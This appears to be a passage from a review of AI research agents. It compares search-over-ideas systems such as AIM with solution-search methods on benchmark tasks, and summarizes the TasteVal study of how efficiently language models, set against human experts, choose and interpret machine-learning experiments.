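An auditor checks that the code implements the idea. If the coding agent built something else, the auditor rewrites the description to match the code, so that the system doesn't attribute the results to the wrong idea. This deals with part of the problem that ARTS addresses. A planner decides how many ideas to test at once and how often to stop and learn from the results.

Choi and colleagues explain when a broad search should help. Suppose only some of the possible ideas could lead to a nearly optimal result, and the agent doesn't know which. Its chance of trying at least one of these good ideas then follows the pass@k formula, with ideas in place of attempts. If 5 of 100 ideas are good, the agent has to test 37 for a 90% chance. If 50 are good, four tests are enough, and the agent should use the rest of its budget on refinement. The calculation assumes that the agent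 recognizes a good idea after trying it. If an idea needs five rounds of tuning before it looks good, testing 37 ideas takes 185 experiments, and the larger tasks in their study allowed only 60.

AIM and the other methods each ran three times on ten tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the five tasks about speeding up programs, AIM averaged 67.0 and the next best system, ScientistOne, averaged 65.4. On the other five, AIM averaged 55.8 and ScientistOne 50.9. ScientistOne also searches over ideas, so AIM's leads don't show that searching over ideas is better than searching over solutions. On the program-speed tasks, the four set-ups that search over solutions averaged 60.6, the same as the five set-ups other than AIM that search over ideas.

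Only two of the ten tasks involve developing a model. On one of them, choosing training data, AIM beat ScientistOne by 16.7 points, which accounts for two-thirds of its lead on the second set of tasks. But AdaEvolve, an evolutionary search over solutions, scored 82.7 on the same task, compared with AIM's 61.8. The researchers suggest that success on this task depended on refining one simple recipe. AdaEvolve couldn't attempt the other model-development task because it required several output files.

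### How efficiently models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well models and human researchers choose experiments, which none of the comparisons above do. It uses eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data and training language models. The model or person being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, does the programming. Each run has up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU and tests one experiment at a time.

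They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A model's *compute multiplier* is the GPU time the expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

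These models had no outside search policy, which supports the view that a strong model can direct its own experiments. However, the final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, much more slowly than the multiplier. Models are reaching good results faster, but improving on those results remains difficult. Only 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved on their chosen solution after the first 30 GPU-hours, though that was twice the share for GPT-5.

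The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a gain was real. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An outside program could easily enforce such a check.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by novelty. None contained a component new to the literature, and most either tuned a known recipe or combined several known parts. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the tasks may not have required any.

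Choosing experiments becomes harder without a clear score. On four of the tasks, the researchers hid the metric and the validation data, so the models had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.
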